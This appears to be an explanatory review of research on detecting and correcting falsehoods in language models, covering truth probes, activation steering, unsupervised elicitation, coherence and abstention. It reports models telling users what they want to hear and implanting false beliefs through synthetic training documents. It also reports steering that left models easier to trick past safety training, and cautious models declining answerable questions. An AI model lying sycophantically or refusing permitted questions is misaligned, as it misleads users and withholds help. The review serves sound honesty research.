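In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction and ethical judgements. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one kind also worked well on the others. But it almost completely failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which the model tells users what they want to hear (AUROC about 0.55).

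To collect these lies, the researchers asked the model a science or math question, then asked it again with a message from a user who claimed expertise and preferred another answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the new answer as a lie, whether or not the first answer was true. The test therefore measures honesty more than truthfulness. The probes also failed when the prompt told the model to play a dishonest person. In that case, a true statement counted as a lie because it went against the user's expectations.

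When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the kinds, it did well on every one. The activations evidently contain a direction that covers sycophantic lies, but training a probe only on ordinary true and false statements doesn't find it. The combined probe's training data included labelled sycophantic lies, and the researchers warn that a broadly trained probe could still miss a new form of deception.

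The training that turns a model into an assistant may partly explain the poor transfer. For this comparison, the researchers trained probes on all the kinds of truth except ethical judgements. On sycophantic lies, the probes had an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, but 0.62 in the 70-billion-parameter assistant version and 0.59 in the 8-billion-parameter one.

### Errors that look like recall

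A probe might also detect whether the model is recalling something, regardless of whether what it recalls is true. When asked where Barack Obama was born, a model may answer Chicago, because the training text often mentions him together with that city. The right answer is Honolulu. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, call such an error an associated hallucination. They contrast it with an unassociated one, such as naming Portland as the birthplace of someone the model knows nothing about. (Their example of a correct answer based on the same association, that Obama studied in Chicago, is itself false. He taught there.)

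They separated the two kinds by blocking the model's attention to the name in the question and measuring how much its predictions changed. An error counted as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. Of Llama 3 8B's 8,787 wrong answers, 16 percent were associated.

Existing methods distinguished unassociated errors from correct answers with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93, but managed only 0.48 to 0.69 for associated errors. The researchers also trained the model to decline questions it had got wrong while still answering those it had got right. It learned to decline 82 percent of the questions in the unassociated group but only 33 percent in the associated group.

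Some of this difference is due to the definition of an associated error, since by definition these errors depend on the name at least as much as correct answers usually do. But associated errors also resembled correct answers in ways the definition did not guarantee. For instance, the activations for the name were about as strong for associated errors as for correct answers, and weaker for unassociated errors.

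These results suggest that probes are best at catching unassociated errors, which the model makes when it has little relevant information. Such errors are most common for obscure subjects, where they made up 94 percent of all answers. For the most popular subjects, 34 percent of answers were unassociated errors and 14 percent were associated errors, so almost three in ten errors were associated ones, which are hard to detect. Imitative falsehoods, such as the claim that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, are probably associated errors too, because the training text so often links broken mirrors with bad luck.

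### Falsehoods that a model has learned

A probe may have nothing to detect if a model learned a falsehood from its training text the same way it learns facts. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Believe It or Not* by implanting false claims. For each claim, they had a language model write 40,000 documents that treated it as true, mixed these with ordinary web text, and trained Llama 3.3 70B on the result. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Others included a golfer's decision about which tour to join and an inverse cube law of gravity. Although this training changes the weights, it lets researchers test probes on falsehoods whose source they know.

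They then applied ordinary truth probes trained on general knowledge questions. Except for the most absurd claims, the probes mostly classified the implanted falsehoods as true and the original facts as false.

The probes gave similar results when a persuasive prompt, instead of training, supplied the false claim. But when challenged, the prompted models often dropped the claim, while the trained ones usually defended it. A probe can therefore classify a claim as true even when the model would readily abandon it.

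In a stricter experiment, the researchers looked for any linear probe that could expose the falsehoods. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 20 false and 20 true claims, and added 20 topics that the model had not been trained on. They then trained probes to separate true from false statements on 59 of these 60 topics and tested them on the remaining one. The implanted falsehoods were labelled false, so the probes could learn any feature that distinguished them from true statements.

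The probes caught most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. They missed every false claim about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about recent events before that date. No linear probe of this kind could distinguish these claims from genuine knowledge.

Slocum and colleagues caution that the model does not necessarily disbelieve a falsehood that the probes caught. The invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the probes may have picked up on such differences.

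Longer reasoning had almost no effect on the false beliefs either. Slocum and colleagues implanted six false claims in Qwen3 32B, told it to look for contradictions, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. On the cake-baking question, the model noted that 350°F is common advice but still settled on 450°F.

This limits what steering can do. If a model's activations represent a falsehood as true, moving them in the "true" direction should strengthen the falsehood.

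### Probes that work on new questions

Probes trained on one question set often do much worse on another. One reason may be that they learn shortcuts, such as the typical length of a right answer in the training set. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to remove these shortcuts.

They add the word "True" or "False" after each of the model's own answers and train the probe to detect whether that word is correct. The word is correct if it is "True" after a right answer or "False" after a wrong one. Every answer appears with both words, so neither the answer's length and style nor the added word predicts the label on its own. The probe can do better than chance only by combining the word with some information about whether the answer is right.

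The researchers trained both ordinary and balanced probes on TriviaQA and tested them on two other sets of factual questions, HaluEval and PopQA. PopQA includes many obscure subjects. The table gives the AUROC:

| Model | HaluEval, ordinary | HaluEval, balanced | PopQA, ordinary | PopQA, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
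| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

The balanced probes did better in five of the six comparisons. On TriviaQA itself, the ordinary probes did better for Gemma and Llama, as expected if they relied on shortcuts specific to that set. But the probes also differ in where they read activations. The balanced probes use those at the added word, while the ordinary ones use those at the end of the answer. The added word may lead the model to evaluate the answer, much as the instruction to judge correctness changed the truth directions in the study by Poulis and colleagues. The experiment does not separate this effect from the effect of the balanced labels.

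Even with the best score in the table, 0.74, the probe ranks a wrong answer above a right one about a quarter of the time. The models are also small. Still, some of the signal carries over to new questions, which is evidence that probes learn more than the quirks of one dataset.

The probes in the table are small neural networks, which beat the best linear probes on TriviaQA by 0.05 to 0.10. When the researchers compressed Gemma's 2,304 activations to 256 dimensions before training the probe, it did as well on PopQA as it had with all 2,304, but with 16 dimensions it did no better than chance. If the signal for obscure facts is spread over so many dimensions, adding one fixed vector may miss most of it. Qwen's results on PopQA suggest otherwise, since a simple difference of averages reached 0.67, against 0.57 for the neural network.

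### Does steering correct wrong answers?

A direction in a model's internal states can indicate that an answer is wrong without influencing the answer. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested whether the direction that a probe uses to detect errors can also be used to fix them. They used 500 TriviaQA questions and seven models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, ranging from 117 million to 7 billion parameters.

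For each model, they computed the average difference in activations between right and wrong answers. They added this difference to the activations at one layer, at the last position before the answer began, and then let the model answer as usual. They tried six strengths, from −3 to +3 standard deviations. No wrong answer became right in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

Roy and colleagues offer two explanations. The direction may accompany errors without causing them, or the steering may have been too crude. They steered the model only once, at one layer, before the first token. *Inference-Time Intervention* is much stronger because it acts on many attention heads at every token. Of the six steering strengths, three pushed in one direction and three in the opposite direction, so at most three could have pushed towards the truth. The study leaves open whether steering at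 several layers or positions, or in larger models, would work better.

A reported total of exactly zero corrected answers is also suspicious. The seven models gave more than 2,000 wrong answers in total, and steering strong enough to change many of them should have made a few right by luck. Roy and colleagues report the same zero when the models sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.7, where asking again would correct some answers even without steering. The steering may have made the answers unreadable, or the program may have failed to recognise right ones, so the result is weaker evidence against steering than 42 failures would normally be.

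Ying and colleagues' evidence is more informative because they measured changes in probability as well as whether answers flipped. They steered Llama 3.1 8B on SimpleQA Verified. For each question, they compared the probability of the right answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name, taken from a different question. Directions specific to one kind of truth increased the gap in log probability by an average of 0.05, which improves the right answer's odds against the wrong one by about 5 percent. The general direction reduced the gap by 0.07. If the wrong answer is twice as probable as the right one, the gap must increase by more than 0.69 for the right answer to become more probable.

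The specific directions also changed almost nothing when the model initially favoured the wrong answer, which is where it most needed correction. They had more effect when the model was already most confident in the right answer, widening the gap between the right and wrong answers by about 0.10, mainly by making the wrong one less probable. This is closer to reweighting than to surfacing. The borrowed wrong answers were also easier to reject than the model's own mistakes would have been, since the model preferred the right answer for about nine questions in ten before any steering.

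### Using activations to decide when to intervene

Activations can also help identify which answers need attention. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a predictor on the change in Llama 3.1 8B's activations between the last reasoning step and the final answer as it solved GSM8K problems. The predictor flagged about one in eight solutions as likely to be wrong, and a program then added text to those solutions to prompt another step before the answer.

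Adding the text corrected 26 of the 90 wrong solutions that the predictor flagged, but it also made 14 right ones wrong. The net gain of 12 problems raised accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. Because the correction came from added text, this is not activation steering.

The formula for revision explains why flagging helps. About 72 of the roughly 162 flagged solutions were right. The extra step fixed 29 percent of the wrong ones and spoiled 19 percent of the right ones, a ratio of 1.5. Because fewer than half of the flagged solutions were right, a ratio above 0.8 was enough to improve accuracy. The ratio would have to be much higher for the full test, where most solutions were right. When the program added the text to every solution, accuracy fell by 1.6 points. Adding "Wait, let me double check" to every solution lowered accuracy by 30.5 points, while adding it only to flagged solutions lowered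 accuracy by 0.7 points.

Sun and colleagues also tried steering. They recorded the typical activations at each step of correct solutions. When the activations in a new solution strayed too far from these, the method moved them back towards the typical ones. Accuracy rose from 75.4 to 83.0 percent on six-step problems and from 67.7 to 75.4 percent on seven-step ones. Both groups were small, as the percentages are consistent with 13 more correct answers out of 171 and 5 more out of 65. Accuracy hardly changed on problems with five steps or fewer.

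So steering can correct some errors, at least in long calculations. But those are errors in deriving an answer, and school math solutions are similar enough to have a typical course. Recalling a fact, such as which band first played at the Boardwalk, does not seem to have one. The error predictor also worked less well outside school math, with its AUROC falling from 0.87 on GSM8K to 0.64 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

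### Side effects of steering

A steering vector may affect more than the behaviour it targets. Researchers usually check for this by testing whether the model still writes fluently and does as well as before on general tests. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) found that these checks can miss serious problems.

In one experiment, the researchers steered models to follow a passage in the prompt when it contradicted what the models had learned, whether or not the passage was true. They then tested the models on prompts that contained only a question and on prompts that also contained a passage on a related but irrelevant subject. For example, a question about who won the 1994 US college basketball championship came with a sentence about the 1996 winner.

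The table shows accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B. The last column gives the range across five steering methods.

| What the prompt contained | Answer counted as correct | Before steering (%) | After steering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and contradicting passage | the passage's answer | 35 | 52–57 |
| Question only | the original answer | 49 | 43–52 |
| Question and irrelevant passage | the original answer | 46 | 21–25 |

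Steering had the intended effect, and the model stayed about as accurate without a passage. But with an irrelevant passage, its accuracy fell by about half. Qwen2.5 7B did even worse, falling from 25 percent to between 1 and 8 percent. The steered models had apparently become more likely to use any passage, including ones that did not answer the question.

Goyal and Daumé found a similar problem when they steered models to stop refusing harmless requests. The models still refused most plainly harmful requests, but they became easier to trick with prompts designed to get around their safety training. Computing the steering vectors with examples of the behaviour the researchers wanted to preserve did not prevent the problem in either experiment. All the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer.

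Steering towards truth could fail in a similar way, though neither experiment tried it. TruthfulQA's questions are about common misconceptions, so a direction learned from its answers might partly represent avoiding whatever most people say. A good check would be to ask the steered model about popular beliefs that are correct, such as that falling cats usually land on their feet, and see whether it starts to deny them.

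## Using consistency among answers as evidence of truth

Supervised truth probes need labels, which don't exist for questions that nobody can answer yet. In place of labels, some methods use the fact that true statements can't contradict one another. They look for the answers to many different questions that are most consistent with one another, whereas voting compares repeated answers to a single question.

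### A statement and its negation

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which looks for a direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones, without using labels. It turns each yes-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", exactly one of which is true, and records the model's activations for both. It then subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe it trains on the results can't simply detect the last word.

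The probe gives each text a probability of being true, p(yes) or p(no). Training minimises this loss, averaged over the questions:

loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term penalises pairs in which neither probability is close to zero. The loss is 0.25 when both probabilities are 0.5. It falls to 0.05 when they are 0.9 and 0.2, and to zero when they are 1 and 0.

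Swapping the two probabilities leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss can't be used to tell which text is true. Burns and colleagues scored each probe under both possible assignments of true and false and reported the better result, which uses a little information from the labels.

Across ten datasets and five models from 2021 or earlier, CCS averaged 71.2 percent accuracy. Asking the models directly, with the cut-off set so that half the answers were "yes", gave 67.2 percent, and a probe trained on labels reached 83.7 percent. In one model, UnifiedQA, a prompt that began with wrongly answered questions cut the accuracy of direct answers from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, but CCS stayed above 82 percent. The model may have kept knowledge that it stopped expressing, but Burns and colleagues noticed that correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so direct answers may have become less accurate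 only because the prompt was unusual.

### Other properties that pass the same test

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach a loss of zero by tracking any yes-no property of a question, not just truth. If the property h has a value of 1 or 0, the probe can assign p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h. The two probabilities add up to one and the smaller is zero, so both terms of the loss are zero. For example, a probe could track whether a superstitious person would answer yes. It would give "Does breaking a mirror bring bad luck? Yes" a probability of 1 and the "No" version 0, and its loss would be as low as a perfect truth probe's.

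The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find one. To test this in practice, Farquhar and colleagues asked Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 percent, which is chance. Many of the CCS probes had instead learned to identify the added word perfectly.

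In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's. Farquhar and colleagues admit that the probes might only have detected whether the same word, such as "positive", appeared twice. Another experiment avoids this problem because Alice never states her view. In the prompt's examples, she classifies texts correctly unless they are about companies, which she dislikes. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, then predicted her wrong answers for new texts about companies.

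The consistency requirement also seems to contribute little to CCS's accuracy. Principal component analysis (PCA) ignores consistency and finds the direction in which the differences between paired texts vary most. In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, it scored 70.1 percent, about a point below CCS. Both methods probably find the most prominent difference in the activations, which is sometimes the difference between true and false texts.

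### Labels that predict one another

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, demands much more than that a statement and its negation disagree. It looks for a set of true-false labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others. Its score for a labelled set D is

U(D) = α × Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I(D)

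Here xᵢ is a claim, yᵢ is its label, and P is the probability the model gives to that label when the other examples are in its prompt. The sum measures mutual predictability. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same math problem both labelled "true". The weight α, usually 50, sets the balance between mutual predictability and I(D). Without I(D), labelling everything "true" could get a high score.

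There are too many possible sets to try them all, so the program searches:

1. It labels eight examples at random and removes any contradictions.
2. It picks another example, or one it has already labelled, and gives it the label that the model finds most probable in view of the rest.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries the consistent combinations for that pair and keeps the one with the highest score.
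4. It keeps the new set if the score has risen. If the score has fallen by an amount d, it keeps the set with probability e^(−d/T), where T shrinks as the search goes on.

Accepting some worse sets early on helps the search recover from a bad start. Even when all eight starting labels were wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately. The search took two to four steps per example on average.

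### How good the labels were

Wen and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of judgement: whether a worked solution to a GSM8K problem was correct, whether a proposed answer to a TruthfulQA question was correct, which of two replies in the Alpaca dataset was more helpful and harmless, and which of two blog posts a man had written. The table shows accuracy on new examples after training on labels from each source. The last column gives the accuracy of the best CCS probe for comparison.

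| Task | Reference labels (%) | ICM labels (%) | GPT-4o's labels (%) | CCS probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K solutions | 78.1 | 77.0 | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA answers | 92.0 | 90.9 | 81.9 | 63.0 |
| Alpaca replies | 65.5 | 68.0 | 65.2 | 53.0 |
| Blog authors | 80.5 | 79.7 | 77.0 | not tested |

For Alpaca, a single human annotator supplied the reference label for each example, while the test used the majority view of four people. ICM's lead on Alpaca is therefore over one person's noisy judgement. On the blog posts, human judges were right only 60 percent of the time.

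The labelling leaves the model's weights unchanged, but the scores in the table come from copies of Llama 3.1 that the researchers then fine-tuned on the labels. Putting the labelled examples in the prompt instead keeps the weights fixed throughout. Wen and colleagues used such prompts to compare ICM's labels with equally accurate ones whose errors they had placed at random. ICM's labels worked better, perhaps because they agreed more closely with the model's own concept of correctness. For a larger experiment with Claude 4 Sonnet, they used a version of ICM that fine-tunes the model during labelling and so isn't an inference-time method.

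Without examples, the plain Llama models scored about 60 percent on TruthfulQA and about 50 percent on GSM8K and Alpaca. The labels added no facts, so the 70-billion-parameter model must already have held most of what it needed to tell right TruthfulQA answers from wrong ones. This counts as surfacing an ability to recognise right answers, not to produce them. The model may also have seen TruthfulQA's answers in its training text. Wen and colleagues cite the low scores without examples as evidence against this, but a model that had memorised the answers would still score badly if it hadn't understood the task.

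Good human labels can still help. On two hard tests of reward models, which judge an assistant's replies, most models scored near chance, including those trained on ICM's labels, but a Claude 4 Sonnet model trained on 5,000 high-quality human labels reached 66 percent.

### When something is more prominent than truth

Wen and colleagues also built a task that ICM was bound to fail. They generated pairs of poems, exactly one of which mentioned the sun, and decided that they preferred the one that did. They asked the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance, because the model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. No method could have guessed this preference without labels, but the failure shows that ICM finds a concept only if it is salient, meaning prominent in the model's own way of sorting the examples.

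The more worrying case is when truth is salient but another feature is more salient. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to GSM8K problems, one right and one wrong, and added a distraction to one solution in each pair at random. When the prompt said that a professor had given the same answer as one solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than five points when the distraction was extra punctuation, and less than two when it was a change of tense.

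A model will have learned from its training text that trusting a professor is usually sensible. Here the professor was right only half the time, which a method without labels cannot detect. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a different way of normalising the activations to stop CCS from picking up such features, but Canavan and colleagues found that it brought no appreciable gain on the professor test.

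Canavan and colleagues found a similar result with political statements, without adding any distraction. They asked whether the statements were factually correct, and every method except combining many PCA probes produced labels that matched the speaker's political leaning better than the facts.

The experiment used a substitute for ICM that needs less compute. The substitute also labels examples from the model's own earlier labels, and in previous work its labels were about as accurate as ICM's. ICM probably has the same weakness, but the experiment doesn't show how severe it is.

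The methods also performed poorly under two other conditions. In a test of spotting malicious sequences of computer commands, no method without labels had an AUROC above 0.75 when at least 99 percent of the training examples were safe. A probe trained only on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger reached 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B. In the other test, the researchers mixed math solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer, and the methods gave the opinions about as much confidence as the math.

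### A coherent set of misconceptions

This example, with invented numbers, shows how a false set of answers can score higher than the true one. The model assigns each answer a probability given the other three answers in the same set.

| Question | Popular answer | Probability | Correct answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does breaking a mirror bring bad luck? | Yes | 0.9 | No | 0.9 |
| Can goldfish remember anything for more than a few seconds? | No | 0.9 | Yes | 0.9 |
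| Do people use more than a tenth of their brains? | No | 0.9 | Yes | 0.9 |
| Do falling cats usually land on their feet? | Yes | 0.9 | Yes | 0.6 |

Neither set of answers contains a contradiction, and a CCS probe that tracked either would have a loss of zero. For mutual predictability, the popular answers score 4 × ln 0.9 = −0.42 and the correct answers score 3 × ln 0.9 + ln 0.6 = −0.83, so ICM would choose the popular ones. The popular answers all follow one pattern, repeating what most people say. The correct answers reject three popular beliefs and accept the fourth, and a model that has just seen three rejections may assign substantial probability to another.

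ICM's 90.9 percent on TruthfulQA is only weak evidence that it identifies true answers in general. A method that rejected whatever most people believe would also score well on TruthfulQA, and the same caveat applies to steering.

### When coherence should help

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of when such methods work. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the log probability that the model gives the whole set when it predicts each answer from the ones before it. A program could therefore use the model's predictions to compress a coherent set well. An answer with a probability of 0.9 takes 0.15 bits to store, and one with a probability of 0.01 takes 6.6 bits.

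Suppose that N questions, drawn at random, have known answers, and that the method picks the set of answers with the best balance between matching them and being coherent. If the complete set of correct answers takes B bits, then with probability 1 − δ,

accuracy ≥ 1 − √[(2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N], where G = 2B + log₂ e

With 1,000 known answers and δ = 0.05, the guarantee is 54 percent if the correct answers take 50 bits, but only 10 percent if they take 200. So coherence helps when the model can already predict the correct answers as a set, which requires training text that resembles the source of those answers. Qiu and colleagues stress that this is a worst-case bound and doesn't show that coherence works better than other methods. They have only a conjecture for why it would work with no known answers.

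In one set of experiments, Llama 3.2 1B repeatedly answered 100 GSM8K problems, using its earlier answers to the other problems as examples. Accuracy rose from 24.9 to 35.6 percent after 40 rounds. Individual runs peaked at 45.9 percent on average, typically around round 20. Choosing each run's best round afterwards exaggerates the peak, but the later decline may be partly real, because the researchers also saw text become unnatural when they pushed coherence too far. Meta reports 44.4 percent for the same model using Meta's own prompts, so much of the gain may have come from recovering the model's normal performance.

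Another experiment supports the idea that coherence among answers can reveal errors that checking each answer alone misses. GPT-5 wrote both honest solutions and deliberately wrong but convincing ones for groups of about five related math problems. Qwen3 0.6B, a model far too small to follow the math, gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it saw them one at a time. But honest solutions helped it predict one another more than deceptive ones did. That may be because true steps fit together, or because honest solutions to related problems share methods and phrases.

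Qiu and colleagues address the objection that coherence could just as well lead to a conspiracy theory. They reply that training makes most such theories improbable from the start, because the theories contradict the training text. This is reasonable for fringe beliefs but not for falsehoods that the training text repeats. For a model like the one in which Slocum and colleagues implanted false claims, the false answer may well be the more coherent one.

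### Agreeing witnesses

Philosophers have debated the same question about human beliefs. Coherentism is the view that a belief is justified by how well it fits with a person's other beliefs. An immediate objection, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, is that beliefs can fit together without reflecting the outside world. A related objection is that two equally coherent sets of beliefs can contradict each other, as the popular and correct answers above do.

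The best-known argument on the other side comes from the philosopher C. I. Lewis, who in 1946 considered unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. They could have told many different false stories, so the truth of the story explains their agreement better than coincidence does.

*Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* uses a case with ten equally likely suspects, including Smith. Each witness has a 30 percent chance of naming the culprit and otherwise names one of the other nine at random. One report against Smith raises the probability of guilt from 10 to 30 percent. Two raise it to 62 percent and three to 86 percent.

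Now suppose that the witnesses are only guessing, so that each has a 10 percent chance of naming the culprit. The probability that Smith is guilty stays at 10 percent however many of them name him. Lewis accepted that agreement can increase witnesses' credibility only if they have some to begin with, but Laurence BonJour argued in 1985 that independent agreement is enough even without any initial credibility. The standard reply is a short proof. If one report leaves the probability of a claim unchanged, the witness is equally likely to give that report whether the claim is true or false. If the witnesses are independent, the same is true of every further report, so no number of them can change the probability.

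Independence matters just as much. If the three witnesses all repeat what they read in one newspaper, the second and third reports add no evidence, and Smith's probability stays at 30 percent. Although a model's answers all come from the same weights, much as those reports come from one newspaper, the weights were trained on text by many writers. Where those writers made their mistakes independently, they tend to agree on the truth. Lewis's argument then applies to the training text, and a coherent set of answers may reflect that agreement. The argument fails for misconceptions, because people copy them from one another.

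### More coherent but less probable

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in 2003 that no measure of coherence can guarantee that the more coherent of two stories is the more probable. This holds even when the witnesses are independent and partly reliable and both stories start out equally probable. Erik Olsson proved a similar result in 2005 for witnesses who may be either fully reliable or guessing.

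An example with invented numbers shows the reason. Three witnesses each assert one claim, and two sets of three claims have these probabilities before anyone speaks:

| | Set A (%) | Set B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All three claims true | 10 | 10 |
| Exactly two true | 15 | 0 |
| Exactly one true | 0 | 90 |
| None true | 75 | 0 |

Set A is more coherent by most standards, because its claims tend to be true or false together. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, discusses a measure that divides the probability that all the claims are true by the probability that at least one is. This measure is 0.4 for set A and 0.1 for set B.

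Let x be the chance that a witness asserts a claim if it is false, divided by the chance if it is true. Let aᵢ be the starting probability that exactly i claims are false. Once all three witnesses have spoken, the probability that everything they said is true is

a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³)

If the witnesses are twice as likely to assert a true claim as a false one (x = 0.5), this comes to 37 percent for set A and 31 percent for set B. If they are ten times as likely (x = 0.1), it is 86 percent for set A and 92 percent for set B. With good witnesses, set B is more probable even though it is less coherent, because it is false only if two of them are wrong, while one mistake makes set A false. A measure of coherence depends only on the claims and not on the witnesses, so whichever set it ranks higher, it will be wrong for one of the two groups of witnesses.

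ICM's score resembles Lewis's definition of coherence, in which each claim becomes more probable given all the others. Olsson describes a case where that definition fails. In a certain town, all and only students like parties, all and only people in their eighties watch birds, and hardly any students are in their eighties. Four statements describe a murder suspect as a student, a party-goer, a person in their eighties and a bird-watcher. Any one of them is certain given the other three, so the set would get a perfect score for mutual predictability, though the four statements are almost certainly not all true.

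Qiu and colleagues' definition avoids this problem, because it scores the first claim without reference to the others and an unlikely combination takes many bits to encode. In the simplest case, their measure of coherence is the logarithm of the probability that all the claims are true together. Olsson rejects that probability as a measure of coherence, partly because it makes two witnesses who both name Steve no more coherent than two whose different lists of three suspects share only Steve. With this measure, a more coherent set is more probable by definition, but the probabilities are the model's own. If the model learned from its training text that goldfish forget everything within seconds, an answer that agrees with this will count as both more coherent and more probable.

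## Abstention and other ways a truthfulness score can rise

Voting, revision and consistency checks are meant to change which answer a model gives. A model can also make fewer false statements by answering fewer questions. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. If it withholds the 30 answers it is least sure of, and 22 of those are wrong, its false statements fall from 40 to 18 and its true ones from 60 to 52.

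This looks like progress on some scores but not on others. The table compares it with withholding 30 answers at random and with withholding every answer.

| | Answers all | Declines 30 doubtful | Declines 30 at random | Declines all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 52 | 42 | 0 |
| Wrong answers | 40 | 18 | 28 | 0 |
| Questions with no false answer (%) | 60 | 82 | 72 | 100 |
| Right when attempted (%) | 60 | 74 | 60 | – |
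| Right minus wrong | 20 | 34 | 14 | 0 |

TruthfulQA defines truthfulness as the share of questions to which a model gives no false answer. This share rises by 12 points even when the model declines at random. Accuracy on attempted questions rises only if the model can partly predict which of its answers are wrong. Declining on the basis of such predictions therefore uses information in the weights about the model's own reliability, but it doesn't supply any of the missing answers.

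How often a model should decline to answer depends on the penalty for a mistake. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses p points, and declining scores 0, answering scores better than declining on average only when the chance of being right exceeds p/(1 + p). That threshold is 50 percent when a mistake loses as many points as a right answer earns, and 75 percent when it loses three times as many.

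Real models differ in the same way. *KGHaluBench* (2026) tested models' knowledge of entities such as people and places. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both described 38.8 percent of them correctly. Llama described 30 percent falsely and declined to describe the rest, about 31 percent, while Gemma described 58.7 percent falsely and declined fewer than 3 percent.

A cautious model also tends to decline questions it could have answered. *PhantomBench*, which asks about invented concepts, found that the models most likely to decline those questions were also relatively likely to decline questions about real concepts. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), an instruction to abstain when evidence was missing stopped GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from making anything up on a 50-item test, but both then declined 10 percent of the items they could have answered. The same study ran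 a stress test on 100 TruthfulQA questions that counted every refusal as correct, so a program that always printed "ABSTAIN" would have scored 100 percent.

### Declining when the samples disagree

To decline the right questions, a model needs some signal of doubt. One widely used signal is semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues proposed in 2023. The model answers the same question several times, and a program groups the answers by meaning, putting two together if each implies the other. It then computes

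H = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c

where p_c is the share of answers with meaning c. If five of ten answers to the Boardwalk question name Oasis, three name a second band and two name a third, H is about 1.5 bits. If all ten name Oasis, H is zero, however differently they are worded. The system declines to answer when H is above some threshold. A majority vote would return the most common answer in both cases.

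This can't work when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied such errors by drawing 15 samples per question at a temperature of 0.5. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 samples and the greedy answer had the same meaning. For each model, they built one test set in which every wrong answer was self-consistent and another in which every wrong answer varied between samples. The table shows how well several detectors separated wrong answers from right ones for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, measured by AUROC (0.5 is chance).

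| Detector | Repeated errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| P(True) | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Probe trained on different questions | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Probe trained on similar questions | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| The same, plus a probe on a second model | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from the definition of a repeated error. Such an error has an entropy of about zero, the lowest possible value, so a right answer can tie with it but can hardly look safer. Across four models and two question sets, semantic entropy scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on repeated errors. The other detectors also got worse, which is more informative because the definition doesn't involve the model's internal states or its assessment of its own answer.

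If all 18 remaining wrong answers in the worked example were repeated errors, an entropy threshold could remove them only by also removing every right answer the model gives just as consistently. So the false statements this kind of filter leaves in are the ones that look most certain.

Errors that a model repeats across samples may make up a growing share of all errors as models get larger. Tan and colleagues compared models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and found that errors that varied between samples became much rarer with size, while repeated errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Althoubi found that written reasoning also makes a model's wrong answers coincide more often.

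Tan and colleagues suggest that repeated errors may come from widespread misconceptions in the training text, but they did not test this. Their own results give some evidence against it, because Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B repeated one. A misconception common in training text should have affected both models more often than that, although the larger model may have learned the correct answers. A probe on a second model helps because this overlap is low, but the probe relies on labels as well as on what the second model has learned.

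### How often current models guess

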